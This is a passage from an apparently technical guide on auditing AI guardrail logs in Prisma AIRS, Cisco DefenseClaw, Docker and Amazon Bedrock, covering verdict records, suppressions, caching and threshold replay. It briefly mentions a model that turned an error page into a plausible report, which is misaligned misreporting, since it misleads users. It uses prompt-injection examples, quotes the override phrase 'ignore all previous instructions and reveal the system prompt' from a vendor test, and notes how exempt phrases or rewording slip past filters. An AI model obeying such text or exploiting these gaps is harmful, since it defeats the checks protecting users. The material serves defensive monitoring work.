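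A caller can set `transaction_id` to its own identifier of up to 100 characters, and the service copies it into the reply and the detailed report. Here too, the application's request identifier is safer to use than a trace identifier.

Suppose the application in the earlier example sends the hostile web page to Prisma and also to a scanner from F5, another security company. F5's *Get scan* lists a record with its own ID, a set of results from individual scanners and an object called `externalMetadata`. The name suggests a place for values from the customer's system, though a developer should test whether F5 returns them unchanged. The application could send `req-41c7` to both vendors and store these rows:

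| Request | Source | Vendor's scan ID | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| req-41c7 | Prisma AIRS | `7b1e…` | passed | allow (recommended) |
| req-41c7 | F5 | `c930…` | flagged | none |
| req-41c7 | application | none | flagged | block (taken) |

Even if a vendor has no field for outside identifiers, the application can log the vendor's scan ID next to its own request ID as soon as the reply arrives. If the application retries a call, the request will have two scan IDs from the same vendor, and the log should keep both.

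These rows also help when a company sends its Prisma logs to a central security log. A sample entry in Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS API Scan Logs* contains the `scan_id` but none of the caller's identifiers, so the application's rows would link the two. The entry's `verdict` field holds "Block", which is an action, whereas the `verdict` field in the detailed report holds "malicious" or "benign".

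The entry links to the session in Strata Cloud Manager instead of including the prompt. Palo Alto Networks cites storage costs and the exposure of personal data as reasons for this. The link is useful only while the vendor keeps the session and the investigator has access to it.

### What the three views count

Strata Cloud Manager has three views of this data, and a number from one can't stand in for a number from another.

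| View | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scan log | API calls, text records and threats, with benign scans included | calls that never reached the scanner |
| Sessions view | sessions, with and without violations | links between calls that share no identifier |
| Violations view | individual scans that ended in a block | benign scans, threats the policy allowed, background scans and other Prisma products |

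The scan log is the broadest log, with columns that include the scan ID, profile, application, model, verdict and action. Its count of API calls can exceed the number of user requests, because an application that scans prompts and responses separately makes two calls for each request.

Some requests may leave no verdict anywhere. The service refuses calls with error code 429 when a customer exceeds its rate limit, and it may also do so during a short burst when the customer is under the limit. An application that fails open would let those requests through. Palo Alto Networks doesn't explain whether the scan log counts refused calls, so the application should record each one as a failed check.

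According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Sessions and API Application Views*, the service groups calls that share an identifier into a session and, if the caller sends none, creates a new identifier for every call. If an application handles 1,000 conversations of ten calls each, and 50 of them contain one violation apiece, the dashboard shows violations in 5% of sessions when the caller sends one identifier per conversation. Without those identifiers, it shows 10,000 sessions and a rate of 0.5%. A developer who adds the missing identifiers could therefore raise the reported rate tenfold even though the number of violations hasn't changed.

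The violations view is the narrowest, although Palo Alto Networks calls it the primary interface for investigating blocked traffic. It shows only scans in which the caller waited for the answer, a detector returned "malicious" and the policy blocked the content. If an operator switches a detector from "block" to "allow", its findings should no longer appear in this view, though the detector still makes them. The view also omits attacks that the detectors miss.

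### One count with several explanations

A fall in the number of flags can mean that fewer attacks are arriving or that the detectors have stopped catching them. The number of flags depends on both:

flags = attacks × recall + benign requests × false positive rate

Suppose an application receives 100,000 requests in a week, including 500 attacks. The detectors catch 70% of the attacks and wrongly flag 0.05% of the benign requests. That gives 350 correct flags and about 50 false ones, or 400 in total. The following week the application again receives 100,000 requests, but the dashboard shows only 200 flags. Either of these explanations fits:

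| | Attacks | Recall | Correct flags | False flags | Total | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 500 | 70% | 350 | 50 | 400 | 150 |
| Fewer attacks | 214 | 70% | 150 | 50 | 200 | 64 |
| Weaker detection | 500 | 30% | 150 | 50 | 200 | 350 |

The number of missed attacks has either fallen by more than half or more than doubled. Checking every flag by hand wouldn't show which, since reviewers would find 150 correct flags and 50 false ones in both cases. Many other combinations of attack count and recall fit equally well, such as 300 attacks and a recall of 50%. A lower false positive rate alone could not explain the drop in flags, because the 350 correct flags would remain.

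The count in the violations view can also fall because an operator changed a detector's action. If one detector produced half of the 400 blocks and an operator changed its action to "allow", the count would drop to 200 with no change in the attacks or the detectors. The operator can rule this out by comparing the verdicts and actions in the scan log.

To tell the other explanations apart, the operator needs requests that it knows are attacks or harmless. It can have people review a random sample of unflagged traffic, or it can run a fixed set of test attacks. If the detectors caught 70 of 100 test attacks in the first week and 30 in the second, weaker detection would be the more likely explanation, at least for attacks like those in the test.

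The operator has to keep test traffic out of the ordinary counts, because those 70 detections would otherwise look like real attacks. According to Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026), the company's automated attack-testing product has helped with this since April by including a header, `x-airs-red-teaming-trace-id`, in every request it sends. The application still has to copy the header's value into its own log.

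### Exclusions that outlast their reasons

Reviewers who work from a list of blocked scans see a detector's false alarms but not its misses, so most of what they learn will lead them to make it flag less. Palo Alto Networks recommends using the violations view to refine security profiles and reduce false positives. Each such change may be sensible, but the effects can accumulate over the years.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, measured this build-up in a different kind of detector, rules that search computer logs for signs of an intruder. They used SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules with a nine-year revision history. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer can add an *exclusion*, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alert. For example, one rule looks for programs that access the memory of a Windows process that attackers target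 to steal passwords. In November 2021, a maintainer added the Windows program `taskhostw.exe` to the rule's exclusions.

The researchers examined 8,234 revisions to 2,355 rules. They counted a revision as a new exclusion if it increased the number of exclusion conditions, or of values inside them, without increasing the number of conditions that select events. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. In 31% of the additions, the maintainer only appended a value to an existing list, which a comparison of the rules' structure wouldn't detect.

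The researchers estimate that 89.9% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. Exclusions on the only rule for an attack technique lasted about as long as those on rules with alternatives, but there were only 71 of the first kind, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers suggest that exclusions last because maintainers review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion removes those alerts. About half of the removals came within six months, which fits this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly.

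The counts depend on an imperfect test. One of the researchers labelled 120 revisions by hand and couldn't decide on 27 of them. He agreed with the test in 48 of the 58 decided cases where it had found an exclusion, a precision of 0.83. The estimated recall of 0.91 is less certain. The test found no change to the exclusions in 5,861 revisions, and only 13 of the decided labels came from that group. All 13 agreed with the test, but an error rate of 5% would often produce the same result. At that rate, the test would have missed about 290 more exclusions, so the true number would be higher and recall would be near 0.76. The method for detecting removals can also mistake the removal of one exclusion for the removal of another, so the true persistence may be higher than 86.7%.

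SigmaHQ is also a shared collection that many organisations copy from, so the study doesn't show how any one company manages its own rules. The researchers couldn't tell which exclusions were mistakes either, because that depends on the software each organisation runs.

The finding applies best to the parts of an AI guardrail that resemble these rules, such as keyword patterns, lists of permitted web addresses and exemptions for particular users. People add exceptions there, too, to stop a visible annoyance, and nobody has a comparable reason to remove them. Attackers might find these exceptions easy to use. In SigmaHQ, a program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the file-path exclusions by choosing a suitable file name. Similarly, a user who discovers an exempt phrase in an AI filter can use the exemption by typing the phrase.

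It applies less well to trained classifiers. Raising a classifier's threshold affects every request, and an operator can reverse it by changing one number. Retraining may remove old blind spots and create new ones without anyone writing an exclusion. The study's figures of 5.4 to 1 and 86.7% therefore aren't estimates for AI filters, and the Prisma documentation has no comparable data on how customers' profiles change. A customer that saved every revision of its profile could measure this itself.

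Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U propose giving each exclusion a review date. An AI operator can keep the evidence for that review by having exclusions change the action but not the detector's finding. The row then shows "flagged, allow" and the exclusion responsible, so a reviewer can later see how often it applied and to what. Prisma's "allow" setting keeps the findings in this way for a whole detector, but the violations view omits everything the policy allowed, so the reviewer would have to look in the detailed reports or the scan log.

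## Cisco DefenseClaw: a local database of verdicts

Cisco's DefenseClaw, an open-source program announced for release in March 2026, checks the traffic of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which can run tools on a user's machine. Its guardrail and database run on the operator's own computer. Prisma customers, by contrast, rely on Palo Alto Networks for much of their record because the detectors run on that company's machines.

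Documentation pages from June 2026 describe version 7 of the record format. According to Cisco's *Breaking changes*, this version replaced a plain text log with a database. The program seems to be numbered separately, since Cisco's release instructions use 0.8.0 as the example. The June pages correct several claims from April and May, often by naming the relevant function in the source code, but a few of them still contradict each other.

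### A prompt's path

A plugin intercepts the agent's call to the language model and sends it to DefenseClaw's gateway, along with any correlation identifiers the plugin has. According to Cisco's *Glossary*, each identifier covers one agent turn and begins with `req_`. A value of the same form appears as `request_id` in the event file and as `correlation_id` in traces.

Suppose the agent puts the text of the earlier example's hostile web page into its next prompt. The gateway first applies pattern rules, such as one that looks for Amazon access keys. Cisco AI Defense, a remote scanner, also checks the text if the operator has configured it. This scanner can serve as the example's classifier, because DefenseClaw's pipeline has none of its own. A judge model may then read the prompt, though Cisco's *Defaults* lists the judge as off until the operator enables it. Under the default strategy, an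 enabled judge can examine a prompt even if the pattern rules found nothing.

DefenseClaw merges the findings, and suppressions remove some known false alarms. Finally, Open Policy Agent, an open-source rules engine, chooses the action. Most of these stages can leave a record in the local event file, the trace or both:

| Stage | Event in the local file | Details in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | `verdict`, stage `regex` | rules evaluated, number of findings |
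| Remote scanner | `verdict`, stage `cisco_ai_defense` | no span of its own |
| Judge cache | none | whether a stored answer existed, rule-pack version |
| Judge | `judge`, and `verdict` with stage `judge` | provider, model, token counts |
| Merging | none | none |
| Suppressions | none | suppressions applied, findings suppressed |
| Policy decision | `verdict`, stage `opa` | policy hash, action, reason |
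| Final verdict | `verdict`, stage `final` | action, on the span for the whole request |

The format has a stage name for each detector but doesn't require every stage to write an event. An operator can check whether every stage does by sending a test prompt and counting the events with its `request_id`.

DefenseClaw ranks findings by severity from 0 (none) to 4 (critical), and its policy blocks those at or above a threshold. Cisco gave the default threshold as 4 in May, but Cisco's *Tuning* gave it as 3 in June. If the judge rates the hostile page "high" (rank 3), a threshold of 3 blocks it, while a threshold of 4 only raises an alert.

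According to Cisco's *Architecture*, the gateway writes the verdict to the database before it forwards an allowed prompt to the model, so the verdict isn't lost if the process crashes while the model is answering. This order is safer than that of NeMo's default engine, which builds its spans only after the request completes.

### What an audit row identifies

The main table, `audit_events`, has 23 columns in Cisco's *Audit store*:

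| Question | Columns |
|---|---|
| What happened? | `id`, `timestamp`, `action`, `target`, `severity`, `details`, `tool_name`, `tool_id`, `destination_app` |
| Who or what acted? | `actor`, `agent_id`, `agent_name`, `agent_instance_id`, `sidecar_instance_id` |
| Which request? | `request_id`, `session_id`, `run_id`, `trace_id` |
| Which policy? | `policy_id`, `content_hash`, `generation` |
| Which software? | `binary_version`, `schema_version` |

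Among the identity columns, `agent_id` stays the same across restarts, `agent_instance_id` changes with each session, and `sidecar_instance_id` changes whenever the gateway starts. An investigator can use them to collect a month of one agent's activity or only the requests before a particular crash. The database has no separate column for the person who typed the prompt. The `actor` column holds values such as `cli:alice`, for an operator who ran a command, and defaults to `defenseclaw`. A company with a shared chatbot would need its own table linking sessions to customers.

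In DefenseClaw, `content_hash` is a hash of the configuration or policy in force, although the name suggests a fingerprint of the prompt. Two rows with the same value therefore ran under the same settings but may concern different text. Microsoft's guardrail records do have a field for a prompt fingerprint. The `generation` number goes up each time someone saves the configuration, so it shows the order of the versions. Both columns are optional.

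An investigator can't recover a policy from its hash, and needs the activity events to see what the policy was. Each event includes the person who made a change, the settings before and after it, and a list of the differences. An operator who keeps the audit rows for years should keep the activity events just as long.

The table has no columns for the score, the threshold, the detector's version or the enforcement mode. The mode matters because DefenseClaw records verdicts without enforcing them in observe mode. The trace includes the mode and the rule-pack version, but operators often delete traces sooner than database records. The `details` column might hold some of the missing values, but Cisco says other programs should treat its contents as opaque, so a query that relies on its layout could break after an update.

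The database has a `request_id` column, but Cisco's list of exported audit fields omits it, so it is worth checking whether exports include it. If they don't, an analyst with only the export may have to join rows by `trace_id`, provided the gateway filled it in.

### Joining the stages to the verdict

The tables `judge_responses`, `scan_results` and `findings` may also be relevant, but the *Audit store* page doesn't list their columns. DefenseClaw uses `scan_id` for scans of plugins, generated code and other components, not for submissions of text as Prisma does, so it is the wrong key for a prompt.

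The query below is therefore illustrative. It assumes the operator has copied the verdict events from the local file into a new table, `stage_events`, with columns for time, request, stage and action.

```sql
SELECT s.stage, s.action AS stage_result, a.action AS final_verdict
FROM audit_events AS a
LEFT JOIN stage_events AS s
  ON s.request_id = a.request_id AND s.stage <> 'final'
WHERE a.request_id = 'req-41c7'
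  AND a.action LIKE 'guardrail-%'
ORDER BY s.ts;
```

For the hostile page, the result might be:

| stage | stage_result | final_verdict |
|---|---|---|
| regex | allow | guardrail-block |
| cisco_ai_defense | allow | guardrail-block |
| judge | block | guardrail-block |
| opa | block | guardrail-block |

`LEFT JOIN` returns the final verdict even if the stage events are missing, so the gap is visible. Cisco lists the action names `guardrail-block`, `guardrail-warn` and `guardrail-allow`, but its *Audit bridge* refers to rows named `guardrail-verdict`. The pattern `guardrail-%` matches all four. If the database uses `guardrail-verdict`, the last column won't show the outcome, and the analyst will need the event with stage `final`.

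The query works for a blocked prompt because the model never replied. For an allowed request, DefenseClaw may check the prompt, the reply and any tool call under one identifier. `audit_events` has no column showing which of these a row concerns, so the query would also pair the prompt's detectors with the reply's verdict. The events record the direction, so an analyst can instead take the final verdict from the event file and match on direction as well as the identifier.

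An "allow" verdict can also result from a failed check. The verdict event's only values are allow, warn and block, so it has none for a check that failed or never ran. In April, Cisco explained that every input gets one verdict even after an error, and that a setting determines whether the error becomes "allow" or "block". Before counting an "allow" as a pass, an analyst should look for an error event with the same `request_id`, or for a `parse_error` in the judge's event, which means DefenseClaw couldn't interpret the judge's answer.

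### How merging hides disagreement

A detector that passes a prompt contributes no finding, so a merged list contains only flags. Cisco described this stage in April as merging the sets of findings and removing duplicates. Three very different prompts could then end up with the same single entry, "injection, high":

| Prompt | Pattern rules | Remote scanner | Judge | Merged finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
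| A | passed | passed | flagged | injection, high |
| B | flagged | flagged | flagged | injection, high |
| C | flagged | skipped | skipped | injection, high |

A reviewer should read prompt A first, because the judge either caught an attack that two other detectors missed or raised a false alarm. Prompt C contains no disagreement because only one detector ran. According to Cisco, DefenseClaw's verdict also includes the name of the scanner responsible, which might distinguish A from B. But a list of the detectors that flagged a prompt doesn't show whether the others passed it or never ran.

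Policy can also override a detector. The setting `cisco_trust_level` determines whether the remote scanner's findings are authoritative, advisory or ignored. At "advisory", if the scanner flags the hostile page but the pattern rules and the judge both miss it, the final verdict is "allow", and only the scanner's own event records the detection.

An operator can preserve this information by writing each detector's result as soon as it arrives, then adding separate rows for the merge, any suppressions and the final verdict. This adds a few rows per request, but an analyst can later test a different way of combining the detectors, such as requiring two flags, without rerunning them.

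### What a suppression removes

DefenseClaw has three kinds of suppression, and they affect the record differently. A *pre-judge strip* deletes matching text before the judge reads it. In an example from Cisco's *Suppressions*, it removes the words "cli", "system", "bot" and "admin" from text to be searched for personal data, because the agent's own software inserts those words. Since the judge sees only the stripped text, an investigator would need that text to reproduce its answer, or the original and the exact version of the strip.

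A *finding suppression* is a rule that discards something the judge reported. In Cisco's example, the judge mistakes ten-digit Unix timestamps, which count the seconds since 1970, for phone numbers. The rule drops the finding if the number is a plausible timestamp. But the British phone number 01632 960001, without its leading zero, is also a timestamp for 30 September 2021, so the rule could discard a correct finding. If the log stores findings only after suppression, nobody can measure how often this happens.

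A *tool suppression* ignores particular findings from particular tools, for example usernames in the output of a status check.

The May and June documentation differ on which findings a suppression can apply to. In Cisco's *Policies*, from May, a suppression could cancel a match from a pattern rule, downgrade the verdict to "allow" and add the field `suppressed_by` to the event. The example also had an expiry date, which would help prevent the build-up of old exclusions described in the previous section. In June, Cisco limited suppressions to the judge's findings. The newer format requires a reason but lists no expiry date, and the verdict event has no `suppressed_by` field.

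In June's format, the trace has the clearest evidence of a suppression because it includes the suppressed findings. The judge's event also has a `findings` field, but it shows them only if DefenseClaw fills it in before the suppression. An operator can test this by sending a ten-digit timestamp that the judge is likely to flag and checking whether the finding appears in the event.

In Cisco's guide to reducing false alarms, the operator first exports two days of findings and sorts them by frequency. If a suppression also erased the finding from the log, the finding would be missing from the next review, as with an exclusion in SigmaHQ.

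### When the answer comes from a cache

Calls to the judge are slow and may cost money, so DefenseClaw briefly stores the judge's answers. According to Cisco's page on the cache, DefenseClaw stores only these answers and still runs the rest of the pipeline. This corrects a description Cisco still gave in June, in which a cache at the start of the pipeline could supply a stored verdict in place of every check.

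DefenseClaw reuses a judge model's earlier answer if the type of judgment, the model, the direction and the full text all match. By default, answers expire after 30 seconds. A policy reload can also increase a counter, which makes DefenseClaw treat older answers as missing.

Suppose a second user's agent fetches the same hostile page 12 seconds later and produces an identical prompt. The judge doesn't run, but its earlier answer still blocks the request. The new row should identify where that answer came from:

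| Request | Detector | Outcome | Source | Original request | Rule pack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `req-41c7` | judge | flagged | new call | none | `default@9e1b` |
| `req-41d2` | judge | flagged | cache | `req-41c7` | `default@9e1b` |

Without the last three columns, an investigator might search the judge's provider for a call that never happened. The judge's explanation and token count also belong in the original row. Neither the verdict event nor the judge event has a field for this link. The trace has an attribute that shows whether the cache returned an answer, but Cisco lists no attribute for the original request.

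The rule-pack version is necessary because a stored answer reflects the instructions and strips in force when the judge gave it. If an operator changes them and a bug keeps the old answer in the cache, a row with only the current version would attribute the result to the wrong rules. The link matters even more in a system that caches whole verdicts, as DefenseClaw's older description suggested, because no detector would have run on the second request and the original scan would be the only evidence behind its verdict.

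Caching also distorts estimates of the judge's accuracy. If 100 identical copies of a harmless prompt arrive within 30 seconds and the judge wrongly flags the first, the log can contain 100 false alarms from one mistake. An accuracy estimate should count that mistake once, although 100 is the right figure for measuring disruption because users experienced 100 refusals.

### Three copies, and what happens when forwarding fails

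DefenseClaw keeps its records in a database and an event file, and can forward them to outside systems such as Splunk. Cisco calls the database authoritative and the other destinations copies, though its *Observability overview* says they are "not identical copies", because the guardrail and the judge write more detailed events directly to the file.

| | Database | Local event file | Forwarded events |
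|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | the lasting record of decisions | following one request through its stages | searching across many machines |
| Default retention | no limit listed | 30 days, with at most five older files | set by the receiving system |
| How records go missing | a write fails, or someone edits the file | old files expire, or an event fails validation | filters, or an outage |

The file with the most detail about each stage is the one DefenseClaw deletes on a schedule. Cisco's *Gateway JSONL log* lists defaults of 50 MB per file and five older files, so the log can hold about 300 MB before compression. If each request writes five events of 600 bytes, the log can hold 100,000 requests. An agent service that handles 20,000 requests a day could start losing stage results after five days if the limit counts uncompressed data. An operator who wants to compare detectors over months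 has to copy the file elsewhere.

The database lasts longer, but it is an ordinary file in the user's home directory, so another program with access to that account could probably alter a row. The table has no hash chain, a method described in a later section that makes such changes detectable. If a copy was forwarded to another machine, an investigator can compare the two.

That copy may be incomplete because Cisco lets operators forward only events above a chosen severity or with certain action names. Forwarding only high-severity events saves money, but it keeps most allowed requests out of the central system. Analysts there can't calculate what share of traffic the guardrail blocked, and they can't sample allowed prompts for missed attacks.

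When Splunk or another destination is unavailable, DefenseClaw queues the events. According to Cisco, the gateway drops the oldest events once the queue is full, but the database keeps everything. Cisco's Splunk instructions instead describe the gateway holding up to 10,000 events and then slowing down the scanners' writes. At 50 events a second, that buffer would fill in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. An operator should find out which behaviour the installed version has, because dropping events loses central records, while slowing writes could delay users.

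The missing events don't arrive later by themselves. The export command writes old database rows to a file, but Cisco notes that it doesn't resend them to the outside systems. The audit format includes the actions `sink-failure` and `sink-restored`, where a "sink" is a destination for events. An operator can use those two rows to find when the outage happened, export the rows from that period and load them into Splunk by hand. Each row's unique `id` prevents double counting, provided the forwarded event kept it.

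### Content, a hash or metadata only

At DefenseClaw's launch, Cisco promised that every prompt and response would stream into Splunk. By default, however, the stored record contains placeholders instead of the text. Cisco's *Redaction* gives this example:

`<redacted len=42 sha=1a2b3c4d>`

The placeholder contains the length of the removed text and the first eight digits of its SHA-256 hash, a 64-digit fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the text changes. Rule names, severities and request identifiers remain readable. According to a May edition of Cisco's *Redaction*, an operator could also turn off redaction for every destination, and the database would then hold the original text.

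Eight matching digits suggest that the same hostile page appeared in two requests, but they are weak evidence. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so a log with 100,000 different texts would contain, on average, about one pair that matched by accident. Someone could also pass off a harmless page as the hostile one by making small changes until the eight digits matched, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. Storing the full hash would prevent both problems.

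A hash doesn't reliably hide short or predictable values either. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so anyone could hash them all and find the two or three, on average, that match an eight-digit fingerprint. Cisco omits the hash for short values, which removes this risk for those values.

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, stores even less. Its AI Governance product records whether an agent may open a network connection, read a file or use a tool. Docker says these audit records contain only metadata and leave out prompts, agent output and the values passed to tools.

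Suppose the hostile page leads an agent to send the user's contacts to an attacker's server. Docker's record could show the user, the sandbox, the server's address, the rule that matched and the decision. It wouldn't show the page that caused the attempt. For web requests, Docker records the path but not the query string, the part of an address after the question mark, where stolen data is often put. A reviewer could tell that the agent tried to contact the server but not what it tried to send.

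Within those limits, Docker's records are more precise than DefenseClaw's about why a request failed. They have separate codes for a matching deny rule, the absence of an allow rule, an expired policy, a failed evaluation and a malformed request, so an analyst can distinguish a real refusal from a check that failed closed. The records also include the enforcement mode. In `audit` mode, Docker records decisions without enforcing policy, so `deny` alone doesn't prove that the connection failed. Docker describes one sample record as a blocked connection even though its mode is `audit`.

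For some network approvals, Docker writes one record when it blocks the connection and another when the user approves it. Both records have the same `approval_request_id`. If the user dismisses the request, Docker writes no second record, so an unanswered request in the log may mean that the user saw it and chose not to decide.

A reviewer can do different things with each kind of record:

| Stored | What a reviewer can do | What the reviewer loses |
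|---|---|---|
| Content | judge whether the verdict was right and test a new detector | wide access and long retention, if privacy rules restrict the text |
| Hash | confirm that a separate copy is identical and count exact repeats | the meaning of the text, and any link between slightly different versions |
| Metadata only | see when, where and under which rule something happened | the means to check the verdict, unless another system kept the text |

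The hash is least useful for web pages, because an attacker can remove the hidden instruction after the attack. The investigator would then have the hash but no copy of the original page to compare it with. Metadata can also identify users. Docker's records, for example, include the user's name, email address and computer name.

An operator could keep metadata and a full hash for every request, and store the text of only a small random sample in a separate encrypted database with a shorter retention period. The sample should include allowed requests as well as blocked ones, so that reviewers can look for missed attacks.

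## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: recording what a filter would have done

An operator who stores the text of only a few requests may still want to know what a stricter filter would have done with the rest. In Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, finding out depends on three choices the operator makes: whether the service returns only what the filters caught or everything they assessed, whether a filter blocks or only detects, and whether the log contains a category or a number.

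### Interventions only, or the full assessment

The ApplyGuardrail operation checks text against a guardrail the operator has already set up. By default it returns only detected content, meaning content that breaches the guardrail's configuration. In one example from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), a harmless question about car brands produces the action `NONE` and an empty assessment. Only the usage count shows that any filter ran, with one unit of text each for the topic and content filters.

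If the caller sets `outputScope` to `FULL`, the reply also includes entries for what the filters checked for but did not detect. These extra entries don't cover word filters or the operator's own regular expressions (text patterns) for sensitive information. For those two, a missing entry can mean either that nothing matched or that the guardrail had no such rule, so an auditor also needs a copy of the configuration.

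The full output is most useful for near misses. A content filter assigns each text a confidence category, and the operator's chosen filter strength determines which categories it blocks, as AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains:

| Filter strength | Blocks | Allows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | high | medium, low, none |
| Medium | high, medium | low, none |
| High | high, medium, low | none |

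At low strength, the filter allows text that it classifies as an attack with medium confidence. The default reply would omit this result because the text did not breach the guardrail. The full reply should include it, with `detected` set to false, so the operator could count how many more requests medium strength would block.

### Blocking or merely detecting

For each filter, the operator can block content, mask it (for sensitive information only) or just detect it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends detect mode for evaluating a guardrail before it affects customers. In the sample result, a filter detected violence with low confidence, and the action is `NONE`.

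Detection also preserves the model's reply, which blocking would prevent. Takakuni (2025), in *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の検出アクションで Detect モードが利用可能になりました*, tried the mode on a short text that the filter classified as an insult with high confidence. The text still reached the model, which followed the rest of the prompt and replied with a list of songs. A reviewer could see from this record that the insult did no harm. The record also shows that the guardrail checked only 4 of the prompt's 37 characters, because the program had marked only that part for checking. A log should keep this count, since a pass applies only to the text that the filter checked.

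Findings in detect mode are easy to lose. The Amazon sample code that Takakuni adapted prints the guardrail's results only if the guardrail intervened, so the original would have printed nothing about the insult. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists a count of interventions but no count of detect-only findings, so a dashboard that relies on the intervention count would omit those findings, as Prisma's violations view does.

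### Scores without a verdict

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced InvokeGuardrailChecks, a detect-only API, in June 2026. The caller names the checks it wants in each API call, without creating a guardrail first. The API checks for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data and returns scores from 0 to 1, and the caller chooses the threshold and the action. AWS designed it for agents, which may take dozens of steps with different risks to complete one request.

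AWS's *Score definitions* lists only six possible scores for harmful content and prompt attacks: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. These scores measure severity, which is how strongly the content matches a definition, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of an attack. ApplyGuardrail's categories measure confidence instead, so a severity of 0.8 isn't equivalent to "high" confidence.

Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, sent the service a request to ignore all previous instructions and reveal the system prompt. The request scored 1 for jailbreak and 1 for prompt leakage, but 0 for prompt injection, so a log that kept only the injection score would make it look harmless. Jinno also compared five English sentences with Japanese equivalents, and four scored lower in Japanese. One insult scored 0.6 in English and 0.2 in Japanese, so a threshold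 of 0.4 would catch only the English version. Five pairs are too few to measure the difference, but they are a good reason to log the language of each request.

The reply format in AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* contains the scores, the positions of any personal data and the amount of text processed. It has no fields for a request identifier, time, threshold, action or model version. The caller therefore has to store every score in its own row, with the first four of these and its policy version. It also has to log:

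- which content it submitted, such as the user's message or a tool result;
- the checks it requested, because a category it didn't request won't appear in the reply;
- any error, such as a refusal because the account exceeded its quota.

The caller should also save the `truncated` flag. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* explains that the service returns at most 1,000 findings of personal data and sets this flag if there are more.

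The missing model version is harder to replace. If AWS changed the model behind a check, the scores could shift and the reply would not show why. An operator can watch for such shifts by submitting the same set of texts every week and comparing the scores.

### Testing a new threshold on old traffic

Suppose an application blocks any request with a prompt-injection severity of at least 0.8, and the operator wonders what a threshold of 0.6 would do. With ten logged scores, the operator can replay the decisions:

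| Request | Logged severity | Action taken at 0.8 | Replayed action at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | allow | allow |
| 2 | 0.2 | allow | allow |
| 3 | 0.8 | block | block |
| 4 | 0 | allow | allow |
| 5 | 0.6 | allow | **block** |
| 6 | 0.4 | allow | allow |
| 7 | 1 | block | block |
| 8 | 0.2 | allow | allow |
| 9 | 0.6 | allow | **block** |
| 10 | 0 | allow | allow |

The lower threshold would block four requests instead of two. A threshold of 0.7 would change nothing, because no severity score can fall between 0.6 and 0.8. The operator can work this out without the text of the requests or any new calls to AWS.

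If the application had stored only "allow" and "block", the replay would be impossible. The operator would know that eight requests scored below 0.8, but not how many of them the new threshold would block. Running the detector again would require the original text, and the detector might have changed since. Stored confidence categories allow a rougher replay that compares the three filter strengths, provided full output was enabled.

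Even with scores, a replay can't supply results from a detector that never ran. In the earlier example of the hostile web page, the guardrail sent requests with classifier scores between 0.40 and 0.80 to a judge. An operator considering lowering the bottom of that range to 0.20 could use the log to count the additional requests that would go to the judge, but not to find out what the judge's verdicts would be.

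The replay also lacks the true labels. Requests 5 and 9 could be attacks or ordinary questions, so the operator learns how many more requests the new threshold would block but not its precision or recall. People would have to label those two requests and a sample of the lower-scoring ones.

Finally, the log records how people behaved under the old threshold. If requests 5 and 9 came from the same attacker, blocking request 5 might have led the attacker to give up, or to reword request 9 until it scored 0.4. An ordinary user who was blocked might have rephrased the question or contacted support. A replay treats the later requests as fixed, so it may overstate how many attacks a stricter threshold would stop.

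### Observe mode

A detector the operator has never used has no past scores to replay. In *observe mode*, or shadow mode, the application runs the new detector on live traffic and logs its verdict beside the current detector's, but acts only on the current detector's verdict. Reviewers then examine the requests on which the two disagree.

Suppose both detectors check 10,000 requests:

| | New detector flagged | New detector passed |
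|---|---|---|
| **Current detector flagged** | 110 | 20 |
| **Current detector passed** | 60 | 9,810 |

Reviewers label the 80 disagreements. Of the 60 requests that only the new detector flagged, 45 are harmful, and of the 20 that only the current one flagged, 5 are harmful. The new detector therefore catches 40 more harmful requests than the current one. Both raise the same number of false alarms, because each raises 15 that the other avoids. The reviewers don't need to read the other 9,920 requests to establish this, because the two detectors gave the same answer on each.

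They still don't know either detector's recall, since the 9,810 requests that both passed could contain ten attacks or 500. A later section considers whether the overlap between two detectors can help estimate how many attacks both missed.

The comparison depends on knowing which detector produced which result, and CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls to its services, doesn't always show this. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, if an organisation's compulsory guardrail and an application's own guardrail both check a model call, CloudTrail lists their assessments in no fixed order and doesn't identify which guardrail produced each one. The operator also has to switch these records on and pay extra for them. But the reply format in AWS's *apply_guardrail* has fields for the guardrail's identifier and version, which the application can copy into its own log.

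A detector in observe mode lets harmful content through unless another detector blocks it. In the example, the 45 harmful requests that only the new detector flagged all reached the model. More would have reached it if the operator had no current detector, or had put it in observe mode as well. An operator can reduce the risk by setting the new detector to block content with the maximum score and only observe the rest.

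### A shadow deployment with rules fixed in advance

The people who build a new detector often also decide when it should start to affect users, and they may read ambiguous results in its favour. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to prevent this by *pre-registering* a trial, or writing down the rules for judging the results before looking at them.

Wu's detector, called an observer, ran in a production agent system that writes regular reports for its user. It looks for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible prose. In one case, a model had written an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on an error page. Five fixed rules check the reports, and a judge reads a report only if a rule fires. The observer's operator had to decide when to trust it, as the operator of a filter against attackers does.

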